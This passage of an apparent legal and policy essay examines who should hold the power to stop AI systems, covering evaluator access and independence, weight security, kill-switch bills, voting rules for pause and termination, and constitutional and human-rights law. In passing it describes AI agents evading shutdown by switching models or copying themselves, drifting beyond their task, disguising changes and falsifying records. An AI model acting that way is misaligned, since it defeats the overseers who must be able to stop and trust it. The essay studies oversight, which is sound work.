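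In *Patel*, the Court struck down a Los Angeles law that made it a crime for hotels to refuse to show police their guest registers on the spot, because hotels had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before facing punishment. An AI regulator could probably demand logs if the company had that chance. Since logs are easy to alter or delete, the law should also require the company to preserve them while it objects.

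Placing inspectors inside a company for months could also count as taking its property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that a California rule letting union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, was a taking that required compensation. But it said that health and safety inspections generally aren't takings when the government makes access a condition of a permit, licence or registration. Its examples included inspections of pesticides, medicines and nuclear material.

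Frontier developers need no federal licence to train or release a model, so Congress would do well to create a licence or registration scheme before demanding lasting access. Sending government inspectors would also be safer than giving private groups a right of entry, which would look more like the union rule. These cases don't rule out a well-drafted inspection law, but they make it hard for officials to improvise one during an emergency.

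### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which is Accenture's AI business. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this arrangement with an open letter in which evaluators argue that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may do careful work, but a harsh report could put Accenture's much larger commercial relationship with Anthropic at risk.

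According to its *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which they meter model use. It can afford this because it raised funding commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it still depends on companies for access. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face intrusion, but they acknowledged that how they drafted and redacted the report was affected by a worry that a harsher approach might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

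The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gets most of its money from fees that the banks must pay, but it decides which examiners to send. An AI regulator could likewise charge developers for inspections and choose the inspectors itself.

In the EU, the Commission already appoints the experts for an Article 92 evaluation, and the provider may raise concerns about them but has no veto. OpenAI, by contrast, can in many cases approve each member of its assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing the company. When choosing experts, the Commission must also consider whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous twelve months. Weighing such ties is more sensible than banning every expert who has them, because many of the people who know how to evaluate frontier models have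 worked with the companies that make them.

Control over publication matters most when there is no regulator to receive the findings. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a copy of METR's announcement, each of the four companies in METR's report could decide what non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR stated that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it said otherwise. That is a good compromise for the public, but a regulator deciding whether to stop a model should see the unredacted version, because the redacted passages may contain the reason to stop it.

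### Keeping the weights safe

Every inspector with access to a model is another person an attacker can target. In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) called both incidents near misses. Stealing a frontier model's weights would do far more damage, since nobody can recall a stolen copy.

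Most inspections don't require a copy to leave the building, because an inspector can run tests on the developer's own machines, as METR does with company computers at Anthropic. For work on its own systems, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its researchers can see only the transcripts of models they have permission to study. The companies have also considered having employees watch evaluators, which might discourage staff from talking freely. Another option they have considered is barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. That would limit inspections while there are so few evaluators, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

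The EU's power to switch off logging creates a harder conflict between confidentiality and security. A developer that can see every query may learn how the inspectors test its model, but the same records could reveal that someone has stolen an inspector's password and is copying the weights. The regulation allows logging to be disabled only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. It would be sensible for someone other than the developer to keep the access log, so that a theft could be detected without showing the developer how its model is tested.

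## Who should hold the right to stop?

No single person or institution is well placed to hold all the power to stop AI systems. The people who see the harm first usually can't stop the system, and the company that can stop it usually loses money by doing so. But the American bills each pick one holder: the AI Kill Switch Act would give the decision to the Homeland Security Secretary, and Senator Kennedy's bill would leave it to the company.

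Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. They cite a September poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. The poll may persuade legislators to create a power to stop AI, but it doesn't help them choose who should hold it. The three questions also depend on one another. For example, a clerk who can freeze one hospital's calendar needs much less evidence than an official who can withdraw a model from a continent.

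### Nine candidates and four tests

A good holder of the right to stop an AI system would learn of danger in time, have the means to act, gain nothing from leaving the system on, and be accountable to someone for bad decisions. The table applies these four tests to nine candidates.

| Holder | Does it know in time? | Can it act? | Does it gain from not acting? | To whom does it answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
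| Developer | Often first about a model's abilities, late about harm in a particular workplace | Yes, if the model runs on its servers | Yes: revenue and its lead over rivals | Shareholders, customers and any regulator |
| Deployer | Often first about harm in its own work | Only over its own use | Yes: the system saves labour | Its customers or patients, and its sector's regulator |
| Individual user | About her own affairs, but perhaps too late | Only over her own agent | A little: convenience | Mostly herself |
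| Affected bystander | May suffer the harm first without knowing its cause | Rarely, having no account or password | No | Nobody, except for misuse |
| Employee | Often before the managers | If the job gives access | Perhaps: a job, or shares in the company | The employer |
| Regulator | Only through reports or inspections | By ordering a company to act | Rarely money, but it may fear blame for a needless stop | The legislature and the courts |
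| Court | Only after somebody sues | By order, usually slowly | No | Higher courts |
| Head of government | Through briefings | Through agencies, if the law allows | Perhaps: growth, allies, an election | Voters, the legislature and the courts |
| International body | Probably last | Mostly through its member states | Its members may | Its member states |

The developer has the most control over an AI system and the strongest reason not to stop it. Even so, companies and other private institutions carried out more of the stops in Perez's incident study than any other kind of holder. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began posting racist messages. That harm was public and embarrassed the company. A developer may well be slower to act when the harm is hard to see and falls on people who aren't its customers.

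Deployers such as banks, hospitals and airlines often see a failure before the model's provider does. An airline can challenge an aircraft manufacturer because it has its own engineers and flight data. But a hospital can't inspect the model inside its agent, Perez points out, so it has to rely on the provider's account. Some companies are trying to get more control by asking AI vendors for something like a kill switch in their contracts, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. A large hospital chain might succeed, but a small clinic probably has too little bargaining power.

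Whoever runs the agent software is in one respect better placed to stop an agent than the model's developer. If the developer cuts off a rogue agent, the software can switch to another company's model. The law professor Thinh Nguyen concludes in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop, because the software is tiny and can run anywhere. That seems exaggerated for a booking agent on a known server, but more plausible for an agent that has spread copies of its software across many machines.

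An individual user may have full control of a system and still be too slow to stop it in time. Perez gives the example of a trading agent that sells its owner's investments faster than she can read the confirmations.

Public bodies have less to gain from keeping a system on, but they can hesitate too. After the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the model on the 11th and the European regulator followed on the 12th. Boeing's home regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to act, on the 13th. Because several authorities had the power to ground the aircraft, passengers elsewhere didn't have to wait for the FAA.

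Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that government should hold the power. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says officials are "very unlikely" to be able to use the bill immediately against cyber intrusions, and "far more likely" to use it in the wrong ways. The Hugging Face intrusion supports his first point, since the victim ended it before anybody knew whose agents were responsible. There have been too few government stops of frontier models to test his second point, but he may be right to worry about power without rules. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a Lawfare article in which Alan Rozenshtein argues that the June export-control order showed the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for using it.

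This objection is strongest against giving the decision to a head of government, who can act quickly but may want to reward allies or punish critics. Voters can remove a bad leader, though perhaps not for years, and foreigners have no vote. According to Mondaq, the June order cut off the United Kingdom without warning. A British hospital that relied on those models had no way to hold the American officials to account.

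Courts are the most independent candidates, but they have to wait for a claimant. They are better at ending a long-running practice, as a Brazilian court did in 2022 when it halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. An international body would face a longer delay, since it would normally have to persuade member states to act. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to slow automated AI development. Such a body might slow development over months, but would be a poor choice for an emergency lasting hours.

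### The button anyone may press

The law lets anyone present press an escalator's stop button, so it doesn't have to choose who holds the right to stop it. In the fatal case near Boston in February 2026, no rider pressed it. According to Perez, two riders pulled briefly at the trapped man, Steven McCluskey, and moved on, while others passed on the adjacent staircase. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator.

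Those riders could see that something was wrong, had a button within reach and gained nothing from leaving the escalator running. But nobody in particular was responsible for pressing the button. After the death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody pressed the button within about two minutes. One later incident can't prove that the campaign worked, but it suggests that people need to know about a right to stop before they have to use it.

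Publicity also encourages misuse. Washington's transit authority once kept its escalator stop buttons inconspicuous because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled him. The British train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

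As a compromise, British railways give passengers a limited power to stop a train. If a passenger pulls the alarm while the train is at a platform, the brakes hold it there. Between stations, the alarm alerts the driver, who can stop at once or continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. The passenger can demand attention without deciding where the train stops. This arrangement depends on passengers seeing a response. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London and the passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no reaction and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

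### What workers may already stop

Some of workers' rights to act against danger let them leave but not stop the work. The International Labour Organization's Convention 155, adopted in 1981, protects workers who leave a situation that they reasonably believe presents an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. The EU's Directive 89/391 similarly protects workers who leave a dangerous area.

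The directive also covers danger to other people. Under Article 8(5), workers who face a serious and imminent danger and can't reach their superior must be able to take appropriate steps to avoid its consequences. Their employer may not penalise them unless they acted carelessly. The hospital clerk might try to rely on this if she disconnected the booking agent. But she would be taking a risk, because a cancer appointment postponed by several weeks may not count as an imminent danger, and the directive concerns safety at work.

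In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld a regulation protecting workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no time to use the normal channels. Two maintenance workers at an Ohio factory had refused to step onto a wire screen about twenty feet above the floor, less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it to his death. Their employer sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them in writing.

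However, the Court pointed out that the regulation gave the workers no power to make the employer repair the hazard or clear other people from the area. In Hohfeld's terms, they had a liberty to refuse, with protection against retaliation, but no power over the work itself. A similar right for the clerk would achieve very little, because the agent would go on moving appointments if she walked away from her desk.

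Under a California rule that followed the 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, any refinery employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of a unit may order one.

Under 30 CFR 250.1930, everyone working at a US offshore oil and gas facility must have the authority to stop work, without fear of reprisal, when a condition could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must comply immediately, and the person in charge must make sure the work ends in an orderly and safe way. Work may resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" decides that the danger is over, and that decision must be recorded in writing.

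AI companies could adopt this rule for training and testing. An engineer who saw test agents communicating when they were supposed to be isolated could halt the test, and a named manager would have to give written reasons for restarting it. The engineer works close to the system and can read its logs, while the company bears most of the loss from a mistaken halt. California and Connecticut already protect certain safety staff at frontier developers who report a catastrophic risk, but that protection does not give them authority to stop anything.

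People with the authority and training to stop may still not do so. Pilots must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for instance because the aircraft is much too fast. They do so in only about 3% of such approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites.

### Where the analogy fails

An escalator rider can see that a man is trapped, but a patient whose scan an agent has moved by three weeks sees only an ordinary text message. A clerk can spot the problem by comparing many appointments, though even she might miss it if the agent recorded each change as a cancellation by the patient. Sometimes no single action looks wrong. Perez describes an assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, which somebody would notice only by looking at all the steps together.

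A needless stop also affects far more people when it halts a widely used AI model. Stopping an escalator mostly inconveniences its riders, whereas withdrawing such a model may affect hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million users could each halt a model, and each did so wrongly only once in 10,000 years, there would still be about 27 wrongful halts a day.

Stopping a system can also be dangerous. A chemical plant that shuts down abruptly may release gas or heat it was safely containing, which is why American law assigns emergency shutdown at such plants to qualified operators. Similarly, stopping a booking agent while it is rearranging a clinic's appointments may leave two patients with the same appointment and a third with none.

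### A person's own agent and everyone's model

These objections are much weaker if the right covers only an agent acting for the person who stops it. If a woman mistakenly stops the agent that buys her train tickets, the consequences will fall mostly on her, so she shouldn't need to prove that anything is wrong. The law already lets people who appoint a human agent generally withdraw that authority at any time, although they may owe compensation for breaking a contract. Everybody could have a right to stop their own AI agent, provided the companies involved were required to supply a switch that an ordinary person can use.

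Some physical equipment should also have a switch for bystanders. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat when the only person at home is a child with no account. He would require makers to fit such equipment with a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use without a password or technical knowledge. Someone who used the control wrongly would stop only that one oven.

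Giving everyone the right to stop an agent that is acting on them is harder to justify. A cancer patient could reasonably insist that a person, not the hospital's agent, handle her appointment. But the same right would let a fraudster stop the agent tracing his payments, and a patient who froze her appointment indefinitely might keep a slot that somebody else needs more urgently. People should therefore have the right to have a human take over the decision, but not to end the activity altogether.

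Existing laws mostly offer a review. The EU AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation and lets them complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account. From January 2027, Colorado will let consumers request human review of an adverse outcome "to the extent commercially reasonable". Perez thinks a review is the right remedy for a loan or an exam grade, because the person wants a new decision and doesn't need to halt the model. But for the cancer patient, a review after the missed appointment might come too late. A better rule would suspend that one change until a staff member had looked at it.

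No individual should have a similar power over the model, because a mistaken stop would affect everyone who relies on it. But individual stops could help a regulator decide when to act. If hundreds of patients at different hospitals asked for a human on the same day, the provider could be required to report the pattern.

Perez proposes something similar for deployers. If a deployer such as a hospital provided credible evidence that a system may need to be stopped, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. The hospital would also report serious incidents to the authority and the provider at the same time, whereas under the EU AI Act it must inform the provider first. The hospital could then influence what happens to the model without being able to switch it off for everyone.

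### Several holders at several points

Perez's broader proposal is to divide responsibility for stopping an agent among several parties instead of looking for a single holder of the right. Each company that controls a point where an agent can be halted would have to maintain the ability to halt it there and do so when ordered. Someone else, such as a regulator, could hold the power to give that order. Everyone whose cooperation is needed to stop the agent would also have to agree to a joint plan before deployment.

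He argues for a binding plan by pointing to the response to the Conficker worm, which began infecting computers in 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together voluntarily to contain it. One participant recalled that nobody could force the members to do anything, because they would have left.

In an emergency, the agency responsible for overseeing the system could also give orders to infrastructure companies. These might include cloud providers, companies that host models, and operators of the gateways that carry an agent's requests to other services. It could do so when necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. Each order would:

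- identify the activity to be stopped and limit disruption to other users
- give reasons, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed that it was still necessary
- state the conditions for resuming and who could certify that they had been met

In the 300-hospital case, the agency could order a gateway to block the agents' changes to medical calendars while everyone else kept using the model. The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security issue orders only to the company that operates the model, and only after a covered incident. Perez's version could also apply to an agent whose operator refused to respond, and before the harm occurred.

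The main difficulty is deciding who would coordinate all this. Perez acknowledges that a single authority with power over every site would have a very difficult job, and that splitting the power between agencies would make coordination even harder. The United States would first have to choose a lead agency, because the June executive order divides AI security tasks among several departments without putting any of them in charge.

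Infrastructure companies may also lack the information to carry out a narrow order. A cloud provider that can't distinguish the booking agents from a customer's other software might have to shut down both. Some cloud providers also develop models that compete with their customers' models, so an order could give them a commercial advantage. Every additional holder is also another person an attacker could impersonate. Perez would therefore require somebody to verify each stop order through a system the agent can't alter.

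### One key to pause, two to terminate

One way to share a power is a two-key rule, which requires two people to agree before anything happens, as when two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile. This protects against one person acting wrongly, but it also lets one person block action. That makes sense for a missile, because a wrongful launch would be catastrophic. With an AI system, however, a wrongful stop and a failure to stop can both do serious harm.

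Suppose each holder fails to act in 30% of dangerous cases and orders a stop in 5% of harmless ones. If the holders' mistakes are independent, different rules for combining their decisions give very different results.

| Who must agree to a stop | Dangerous cases missed | Harmless cases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 30% | 5% |
| Either of two holders | 9% | 10% |
| Any two of three holders | 22% | 0.7% |
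| Both of two holders | 51% | 0.25% |

Suppose two holders each miss 30% of dangers, independently of each other. If either can stop the system alone, a danger goes unanswered only when both miss it, in 9% of cases (0.3 × 0.3). If both must agree, it goes unanswered when at least one misses it, in 51% of cases (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). The 30% figure is invented, but the trade-off is general.

In practice, holders of the right to stop often make the same mistakes. If a regulator and a judge both rely on the developer's test results, they will probably overlook the same danger, so adding the judge would help little. Sharing the power works better when the holders have different sources of information, such as a hospital that sees the appointments and a regulator that can inspect the model.

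The best rule also depends on what the holders want to do. A short pause is usually easier to reverse than a termination, so a single holder should be able to order one on limited evidence. The hospital could pause its own agent, while the provider and the regulator could each pause the agents at all 300 hospitals for perhaps 48 hours. Extending the pause would require agreement from a second holder, such as a court. Termination would require stronger evidence and a hearing, and nobody would delete the weights until the appeals had ended.

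American law already grades some public powers this way. A workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant; the Secretary of Labor must ask a federal court to do so. But under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, when a lawsuit isn't practicable. Slower procedures suit permanent measures. The Federal Trade Commission didn't need to act quickly in 2021 when it made Everalbum, a photo company, delete models the company had built with users' facial data without proper consent.

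A low bar for pausing has its own risks. Staff at 300 hospitals would have to go back to the telephone, and some patients might miss care as a result. A regulator could also terminate a system without a second holder's agreement by issuing one 48-hour pause after another. To prevent this, the law should treat a new pause as an extension if it is based on the same evidence.

The law also needs a rule for restarting a system. The company wants its revenue back, and the official who ordered the pause may be reluctant to admit a mistake, so neither should decide alone. But if both must agree, a regulator that never replies could keep a harmless system off indefinitely. A deadline would help if the law also specified what happens when it passes. An AI booking agent that only made scheduling errors could restart automatically once its provider has corrected them. A model that falsified its records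 should stay off until somebody has checked it.

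## Is this a human right, a constitutional rule or product regulation?

The rules for pausing, terminating and restarting an AI system could go into a human rights treaty, a national constitution or an ordinary statute. A statute can bind AI companies directly and in detail, but a later legislature can repeal it. Human rights and constitutional rules are harder to remove, but they normally bind states rather than the private companies that run almost all frontier models.

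| | Human right | Constitutional rule | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | States | The state and, in some countries, private parties | Anyone the statute names |
| How a state can end it | By leaving the treaty, if the treaty allows it | By a special majority or a referendum | By an ordinary majority |
| Level of detail | A sentence or two, which courts interpret | Usually the same | Triggers, deadlines, technical standards, fines |
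| Who enforces it | National courts, then an international court or committee | The highest courts | A regulator, then the courts |

Some treaties are much harder to leave than others, and some constitutions are much harder to amend. When North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, the UN replied that it couldn't leave unless every other party agreed. But a country can leave the European Convention on Human Rights on six months' notice. An amendment to the US Constitution needs the approval of 38 states, which last happened in 1992. Germany has amended its constitution, the Basic Law, more than sixty times since 1949.

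Perez treats stopping AI systems mainly as a matter for administrative law, the law on how regulators acquire and use their powers. He points out that in 1893 Congress required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes so that the driver could control a train's speed. Congress did this by statute, without relying on a constitutional right. But statutes can change quickly, as when the EU postponed its "stop" button requirement a week before it was due to apply.

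A human right would give a cancer patient a claim, in Hohfeld's sense, that the state protect her, but not a switch to turn off the hospital's AI booking agent herself. The state could meet that claim through a statute that gives a regulator the power to stop AI systems and requires companies to build the means to stop them.

### Can a constitution bind a private company?

The US Constitution mostly restrains government, a limit called the state-action doctrine. It also rarely requires officials to protect one private person from another. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers in Wisconsin had received repeated reports that a father was beating his young son, but left the boy with him. The father then beat the boy so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process didn't require the county to protect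 the boy, because he wasn't in its custody.

A patient would therefore probably have no federal constitutional claim against officials who ignored warnings about the booking agent, and her case against its provider would probably be even weaker. Congress could give her a claim by statute. State constitutions can go further than the federal one. Montana's requires "the state and each person" to maintain a clean and healthful environment. In 2001 the state's supreme court relied on that duty when it refused to enforce a private land sale that would have required a well likely to spread pollution.

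German courts apply constitutional rights between private parties indirectly. In 1950 Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official, called for a boycott of a film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the antisemitic Nazi film *Jud Süß*. The film's producer and distributor won an injunction under a civil-law rule against harming others in a way that offends good morals. In 1958 the Federal Constitutional Court overturned the injunction because the civil court should have interpreted that rule in light of Lüth's freedom of speech.

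The *Lüth* approach could help a patient who already had a claim in contract or negligence, since the judge would have to take her right to life into account. But it wouldn't create a regulator or oblige a provider to build a switch.

Under section 8 of South Africa's constitution, a provision of the bill of rights binds private people and companies where it is applicable, given the nature of the right and of the duty it would impose. If no statute gives effect to the right, the court must do so by applying or developing the common law. In 2011 the Constitutional Court held that a private trust that owned a public school's land had a duty not to impair the pupils' right to education. The trust could still evict the school, but only after the pupils had places elsewhere.

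Lawyers call the application of rights between private parties horizontal effect. A South African court might use it to keep a provider from interfering when a hospital tries to stop a dangerous agent. It would probably be more reluctant to order the provider to design a stop function, because the trust's duty was only to avoid doing harm. Specifying a working switch is also a job for engineers and regulators.

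### The duty to protect life

European human rights law avoids much of this problem by making the state responsible for regulating private dangers. In 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life.

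Public authorities were responsible for the tip, but the Court said that the duty to protect life covers any activity, "whether public or not", that may endanger it. States must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous industrial activities, and must make the people in charge take practical safety measures. If an AI system controlled a chemical plant, a reliable way to stop the system could well be one of those measures.

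The danger in Istanbul came from a single site, and officials had been told about it. *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024) concerned a more diffuse danger. An association of older Swiss women argued that their government was doing too little about climate change. The Court found a violation of the right to respect for private and family life, partly because Switzerland hadn't quantified how much carbon it could still emit. It didn't decide whether Switzerland had also violated the right to life.

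The Swiss ruling gives some support to the claim that a state must regulate dangerous AI before anyone dies. But the Court could rely on extensive climate science and on targets that Switzerland had already accepted. There is no comparable agreement on how likely an AI catastrophe is or which safeguards would prevent one. A court would more easily find a breach if a state ignored a documented danger from a particular system.

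### The Kalkar reactor

Germany's highest court has directly considered what a constitution requires when a legislature permits a technology that might cause a catastrophe. The case concerned a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more nuclear fuel, in the form of plutonium, than it consumes. In December 1972 the authorities granted the first partial construction permit for a prototype near Kalkar. A farmer living within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked.

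He lost in the local administrative court. But according to *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*, a summary of the Münster appeal court's 1977 decision, that court considered the Act's licensing rule unconstitutional insofar as it allowed fast breeders. It thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for a technology with such serious implications for public safety and citizens' rights, and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

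The German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). It agreed that only the legislature could decide whether to allow nuclear power, because the decision had far-reaching effects on people's freedom, equality and living conditions. But parliament had already made that decision by passing the Act, which covered fast breeder reactors, and didn't have to declare separately that it accepted their risks.

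The Act required operators to take every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The Münster court objected partly because this wording left too much to officials. The Constitutional Court compared three standards a legislature could use. "Generally recognized technical rules" are easy to apply, because officials need only find out what most engineers think, but they lag behind new technology. The "state of the art" is more current but harder for courts to establish. The Act's own standard was the most demanding, and the Court approved of it because it would tighten as knowledge improved, whereas the Court thought fixed rules might even make reactors less safe.

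The Court also allowed officials to license a reactor when nobody could rule out an accident with absolute certainty, provided the probability was as low as possible. The more serious the potential harm, the lower the probability had to be. German lawyers call the remaining risk *Restrisiko*, or residual risk. Rybski, who has traced the idea through later judgments, says it is controversial but that the Court has applied it consistently.

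Parliament remained responsible after passing the Act, and the constitution might require it to reconsider if unexpected developments cast doubt on its decision. Where reasonable doubts remained, every branch of the state had to make every effort to recognise dangers early. If the political branches later judged that a danger had some probability, Parliament would have to act. But the Court refused to replace their assessment with its own, because there were no legal criteria for predicting where the technology would lead.

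Politicians stopped the reactor. A parliamentary commission examined whether it should operate, and the Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1982) contains a recommendation and a minority's dissent. Builders finished the plant in 1985. It never obtained an operating licence because the party governing the state of North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power, and the project ended in March 1991, according to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*.

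Parliament later agreed to phase out nuclear power in 2002, gave the plants more time in 2010, and sped up the exit in 2011 after the Fukushima disaster, by 513 votes to 79. Kersten (2012), in *A Farewell to Residual Risk*, argues that parliament didn't need new facts about German reactors to speed up the exit, because it could reassess known risks in light of what had happened in Japan. The German Federal Constitutional Court found the 2011 law largely constitutional, though some operators were entitled to compensation (*Die Dreizehnte Novelle des Atomgesetzes ist im Wesentlichen mit dem Grundgesetz vereinbar*, 2016).

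*Kalkar* therefore suggests that parliament itself should decide whether to permit the most dangerous AI systems and on what conditions. It also allows parliament to change its decision without waiting for a disaster at home. It doesn't establish a right to be able to stop every technology, although a reactor without a reliable shutdown system could hardly have met the Act's standard.

The comparison with AI has an important weakness. Nobody could run a German reactor without a licence, so the state was partly responsible for the risk. Frontier AI developers generally need no licence, so a claimant would have to rely on the state's duty to protect people from private companies.

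### When is a warning serious enough?

The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) applied *Kalkar* to a feared catastrophe from a project that Germany hadn't licensed. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 km from the CERN physics laboratory, feared that its new particle accelerator would create tiny black holes that could destroy the Earth within five years. She wanted Germany, a member state of CERN, to press the laboratory to limit its collisions to energies that older accelerators had already used.

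Three judges declined to hear her complaint, but they set out a demanding standard for the state. The worse the possible harm to life or health, the less probable it has to be before the state must act. An event of "apocalyptic" proportions must be practically ruled out according to current science and technology. Where scientists seriously discuss a route to catastrophe, or can't fully exclude one, the state must take suitable precautions and stop taking part in any activity that creates the risk.

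The woman failed because she couldn't show such a route. Most scientists considered the black-hole scenarios refuted, and even the minority said only that nobody had disproved their models. The judges wouldn't require the state to refute every public warning empirically, since that would make large experiments almost impossible. A complainant must first show that a danger exists, and then that the state has taken no precautions or that its precautions are plainly unsuitable or completely inadequate.

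Someone bringing a similar complaint about AI would have a better chance of showing a danger, because employees of frontier AI companies have called for a way to slow development and the Hugging Face intrusion really happened. But an intrusion is far less than a threat to everyone's life, and the complainant would have to explain how one could lead to the other. Germany could also cite the EU AI Act as a precaution. The Act has gaps, but a court that intervenes only when protection is completely inadequate might well accept it.

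### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, which drafted the European Convention on Human Rights, has also drafted a treaty on AI. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union were among the first to sign it in September 2024, according to Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI*.

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, Article 3 only requires each state to "address" the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose. A state can apply the convention's principles and obligations to these companies or take other appropriate measures, and must declare which it has chosen. The convention also excludes national defence and most research on systems that aren't yet available for use.

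The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence contains no right to stop an AI system. The closest provision, Article 16, requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or other measures for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A party could conclude that it needs none of these and still comply.

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). According to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article, the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe, followed by a waiting period of at least three months. The EU isn't a member, so its ratification doesn't count towards those three. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human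 Rights*, which records signatures up to mid-June 2026, gives no date of entry into force for the EU, so the convention wasn't in force by then.

### Would a new human right help?

Yuval Shany, a professor of international law, thinks existing human rights leave gaps that AI makes more serious. Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, proposes seven rights:

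- access to AI systems
- protection of privacy
- freedom from algorithmic bias and unfairness
- transparency and explanation
- freedom from manipulation by AI
- a human decision and contact with a human being
- accountability for harm

None of these is a right to stop an AI system. The right to a human decision comes closest. It would usually let people opt out of significant automated decisions or challenge them before a person, but a patient could have a doctor decide her treatment while the same system went on deciding everyone else's. Shany doesn't think a patient's consent should be enough to leave life-and-death healthcare decisions entirely to an algorithm.

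People could even use the right of access to challenge a shutdown. If a regulator withdrew a model that disabled people relied on, those users could argue that the regulator had violated their right. Shany allows restrictions for safety and to protect other people's rights, so the regulator could still win, but it would have to show that the shutdown was necessary and proportionate. That burden seems reasonable for a lasting termination but heavy for an emergency pause of a few hours.

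Critics of new human rights worry about "rights inflation", in which each addition makes all rights count for less. They also fear that asking for a new right concedes that current law offers no protection. Shany replies that stretching old rights has drawbacks too. It can turn privacy into a "mega-right" with no clear limits, and it leaves judges to make choices that elected bodies should make. He accepts that the rights to privacy and equality already cover much of what AI threatens, and wants more detailed rules for those rights. He sees a stronger case for a wholly new right to a human decision, because existing law only partly protects that interest.

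His reply works less well for a right to have AI systems stopped. The right to life already supports a duty on states to control dangerous technology, but it doesn't specify how a system should be stopped, when, or by whom. A new right phrased in a sentence or two wouldn't specify this either.

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) avoids the inflation problem by using rights that already have wide support. Negative rights protect people from interference, such as killing or damage to their property, whereas positive rights entitle them to something, such as education. The proposal would make AI systems respect negative rights and place duties on the organisations that develop these systems, instead of relying mainly on states.

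Under this proposal, a court-like body would decide whether particular behaviour violated a listed right. Developers would train AI systems to predict the body's decisions and to discard any plan it would probably condemn. Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that they offer no concrete technical solution and that parts of their argument assume future systems can predict the effects of their actions very well.

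Their scheme is meant to prevent harm, so it would still need a way to stop a system that predicted wrongly or ignored the prediction. Someone would have to build that switch and pay people to use it, which goes beyond leaving others alone. The two ideas could work together, because a finding that a system was about to violate the right to life would be a clearer trigger for a stop than the AI Kill Switch Act's reference to a goal the system's developer "did not intend".

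### A short duty and a detailed statute

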